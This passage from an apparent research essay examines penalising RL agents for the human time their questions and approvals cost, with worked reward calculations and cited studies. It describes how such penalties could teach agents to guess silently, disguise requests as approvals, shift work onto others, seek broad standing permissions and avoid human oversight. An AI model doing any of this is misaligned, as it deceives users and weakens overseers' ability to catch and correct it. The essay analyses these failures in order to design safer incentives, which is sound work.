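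| Request | Value of the user's time | Charge at 35 cents per request | Charge at $3.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-second question | $0.17 | $0.35 | $0.01 |
| Pasting the log, six minutes | $6.00 | $0.35 | $0.35 |
| A phone call, one hour | $60.00 | $0.35 | $3.50 |

The fixed price is too high for the quick question and far too low for the phone call. The hourly price is proportional to the time each takes, but the agent would still increase its reward by handing off a phone call that saved it $4. Only charging the full $60 an hour would discourage every handoff that wastes money this way.

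At the full rate, the handoff stops improving the agent's score once the user's time is estimated at more than 21 seconds. The estimate can be far off and still discourage the handoff, but a developer who timed only the copying and pasting might arrive at 20 seconds, and asking the user would still score higher.

GRPO can be surprisingly sensitive to the price. Suppose again that all eight attempts succeed and only one asks for the log. Dividing by the standard deviation gives asking an advantage of 2.65 at a charge of 34 cents and −2.65 at 36 cents. Without the division, the advantage changes gradually from positive to negative as the charge rises, so a small mistake in the price has a small effect.

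Charging the full price also exposes a problem with the rest of the reward. The developer in the example subtracts 0.002 points for each cent of cost, so a success worth 1 point is worth only $5, which is less than six minutes of the user's time. An agent that asked the user for the log and succeeded would score −0.21, lower than the −0.08 for an agent that read the log itself and failed.

Now suppose the agent needs a new password that only the user can issue, which takes ten minutes. With these numbers, the agent would do better to give up. If the report is worth $50 to the company, the developer should subtract 0.0002 points per cent instead. Requesting the password then scores 0.80, so the agent has good reason to do it.

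### What charging can break

The agent may respond to the penalty by guessing instead of asking. If it loses 0.0002 points for each cent of the user's time, a question that takes the user ten minutes lowers its score by 0.2, so an agent that asks and succeeds scores about 0.8. An agent that guesses and is right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.6 if a checker catches every mistake. If the checker catches only a quarter of the mistakes, guessing scores 0.9, and training favours guessing over asking.

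Agents may already be prone to this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when they reasoned for longer, even though they weren't penalized for asking. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, limiting questions lowered average task reward from 49.4 to 44.7. The study doesn't report how much of the loss came from wrong guesses, but an agent that has used up its questions has to continue without further answers.

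An agent charged per message could reduce the charge by combining several requests into one message. The formula in *Ask Less, Ask Better* charges at least 4 units for four separate questions but at most 3 for one message, however long or confusing it is. Some bundling is good for users, since one interruption may be easier to bear than four. But a message that asks someone to check an invoice, restart a server, choose a supplier and phone the bank still gives them four jobs, and a charge based on estimated effort would include the effort of all four.

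The work may also come after the developer has stopped measuring it. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulated software teams in 432 scenarios to find the cheapest mix of people and agents, counting developers' time, agents' tokens and the damage from bugs that reach customers. With the most capable and cheapest agents, developers in the best teams spent a median of 88 to 90 per cent of their coding time fixing bugs. Bugs that reached customers still cost more than labour did. The results depend on assumed costs, but in a team like this, a charge for questions during development would miss most of the human work.

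If an agent is charged only for the user's time, it can avoid the charge by shifting work to other people, such as by sending a ticket to the IT department or asking the user's colleague to find a file. The charge should therefore cover the work of everyone involved. This is feasible inside a company with shared records, but much less so for a courier or shop assistant the agent keeps phoning.

Charging an agent for the user's time could even encourage it to seek more access. Suppose it expects to need twenty approvals this month, each taking the user half a minute. Asking once for standing permission also takes half a minute, so the agent avoids 95 per cent of the charge. The user may welcome that for small purchases within a set limit, but for full access to their email, the worry that OpenClaw users described may outweigh the time saved. A developer could charge the agent for as long as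 it holds a permission, or make permissions expire. Purchases are simpler, because the developer can charge the agent their face value. If the developer charges only for time, the charge for a $40-a-month server covers the ten seconds it takes to approve it but not the $40.

All these penalties are harder to set when the agent trains with a simulated user, which answers the tenth question as readily as the first. A real person may be tired, annoyed or busy by then. A penalty that rises with each request in the same hour would be more realistic, as would simulated users that sometimes refuse or leave. Developers would still need to time real people, including some who find the work difficult.

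### Does charging teach an agent to avoid oversight?

Contact with an agent gives people a chance to notice that something is wrong. A user who asks why the agent wants a password may discover that it has misunderstood the whole task. If every contact lowers the reward, training may teach the agent to avoid being noticed, perhaps most of all when a person would object. Benavoli and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since a robot defers less when messages lower its reward.

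Exempting useful questions from the charge may not be enough to protect them. In Sun and colleagues' preliminary runs, penalizing demanding questions also eliminated 70 per cent of the good ones. The agent apparently learned to ask fewer questions overall. The experiment did not involve approvals or safety, but there is no obvious reason the same thing could not happen there.

The usual remedy is to exempt approvals and safety questions from the charge. *Ask Less, Ask Better* exempts exchanges that the rules require, such as confirming a customer's identity. A language model decides which messages qualify. It agreed with human labels 91 per cent of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other, but the remaining disagreements mean that some required approvals may still carry a charge.

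Exempting approval requests from the charge also rewards an agent for presenting other work as approval. Instead of asking the user to paste the log, it could write, "Before I continue, please confirm that last night's log shows no errors." The user still has to log in and read the file, but the agent isn't charged because the request looks like a safety check. Reinforcement learning could favour this wording simply because it scores better. *Ask Less, Ask Better* charges for any message that mixes a required approval with another request, which helps only if the classifier recognises the other request.

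It would be safer to have the permission system determine what counts as an approval. When the agent tries to make a payment, the payment software could show the user the amount and recipient and ask for confirmation. That confirmation would not count against the agent, and the agent could not add other work for the user to it. Approvals that don't count against the agent could still become a nuisance, as the OpenClaw user with the repeated permission requests found. The software could remember what the user has already approved, so that the agent has no reason to ask again.

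Questions about safety are harder to exempt in this way, because no software can list in advance everything an agent might need to report. A developer could let the agent raise a concern without charge, but charge it for any work it then asks the person to do. The agent would not be charged for saying "I think this command may delete customer records", but it would be charged for asking "please go through these 400 records and check".

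That rule is one version of a broader reply to the objection: charge for labour, not for contact. The objection counts strongly against fixed prices and firm limits. An agent that has used its three questions on trivial matters may have none left when it is about to delete the wrong database. A price on effort discourages quick warnings less, since ten seconds at $60 an hour cost only 17 cents. But interruptions are still a burden, and if contact were free, an agent could send a hundred ten-second messages a day. A small charge for routine questions seems reasonable, provided that warnings and required approvals remain free.

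Another reply is to penalise silent errors at least as much as questions. This is too weak as it stands, because a question always incurs its charge, while a guess may be right and a wrong guess may go unnoticed. Let $c$ be the charge for asking, $p$ the chance that a guess is right, $d$ the chance that a checker catches a wrong one, and $L$ the reward the agent loses when that happens. If the answer would settle the matter, asking scores higher only when

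$$c < (1-p)\,d\,L$$

In the earlier example, the agent loses 0.2 points for asking a question, 40 per cent of its guesses are wrong, and the checker catches a quarter of those. A caught guess already loses the agent the 1 point for success, so an extra penalty of 0.2 raises $L$ to 1.2. Guessing then still scores 0.88 on average, against 0.80 for asking. $L$ would have to exceed 2 before asking scored higher. For wrong guesses to lose as much on average as a full failure, the developer would have to set $L$ to 4, which is one divided by the detection rate.

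Penalties of that size are hard to use when auditors check only a few finished tasks. If they inspect 5 per cent, $L$ would have to be 20. In training, developers can avoid the problem by building tasks whose missing facts they already know, so they can detect every wrong guess. The penalty should apply only when the agent hides its assumption. If the agent states the assumption clearly and the user can easily correct it, acting first may be best for both of them. But an agent could attach a list of thirty assumptions to every result and leave the user to find the wrong one.

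A developer can also leave the penalty for human effort out of training. REVOIR applies its penalties when it decides whether to ask the user a question, so users can change them without retraining the model, and the model can't learn a general aversion to contacting people. However, REVOIR uses extra computation to simulate the user's answers, and it will choose badly if those simulations are wrong.
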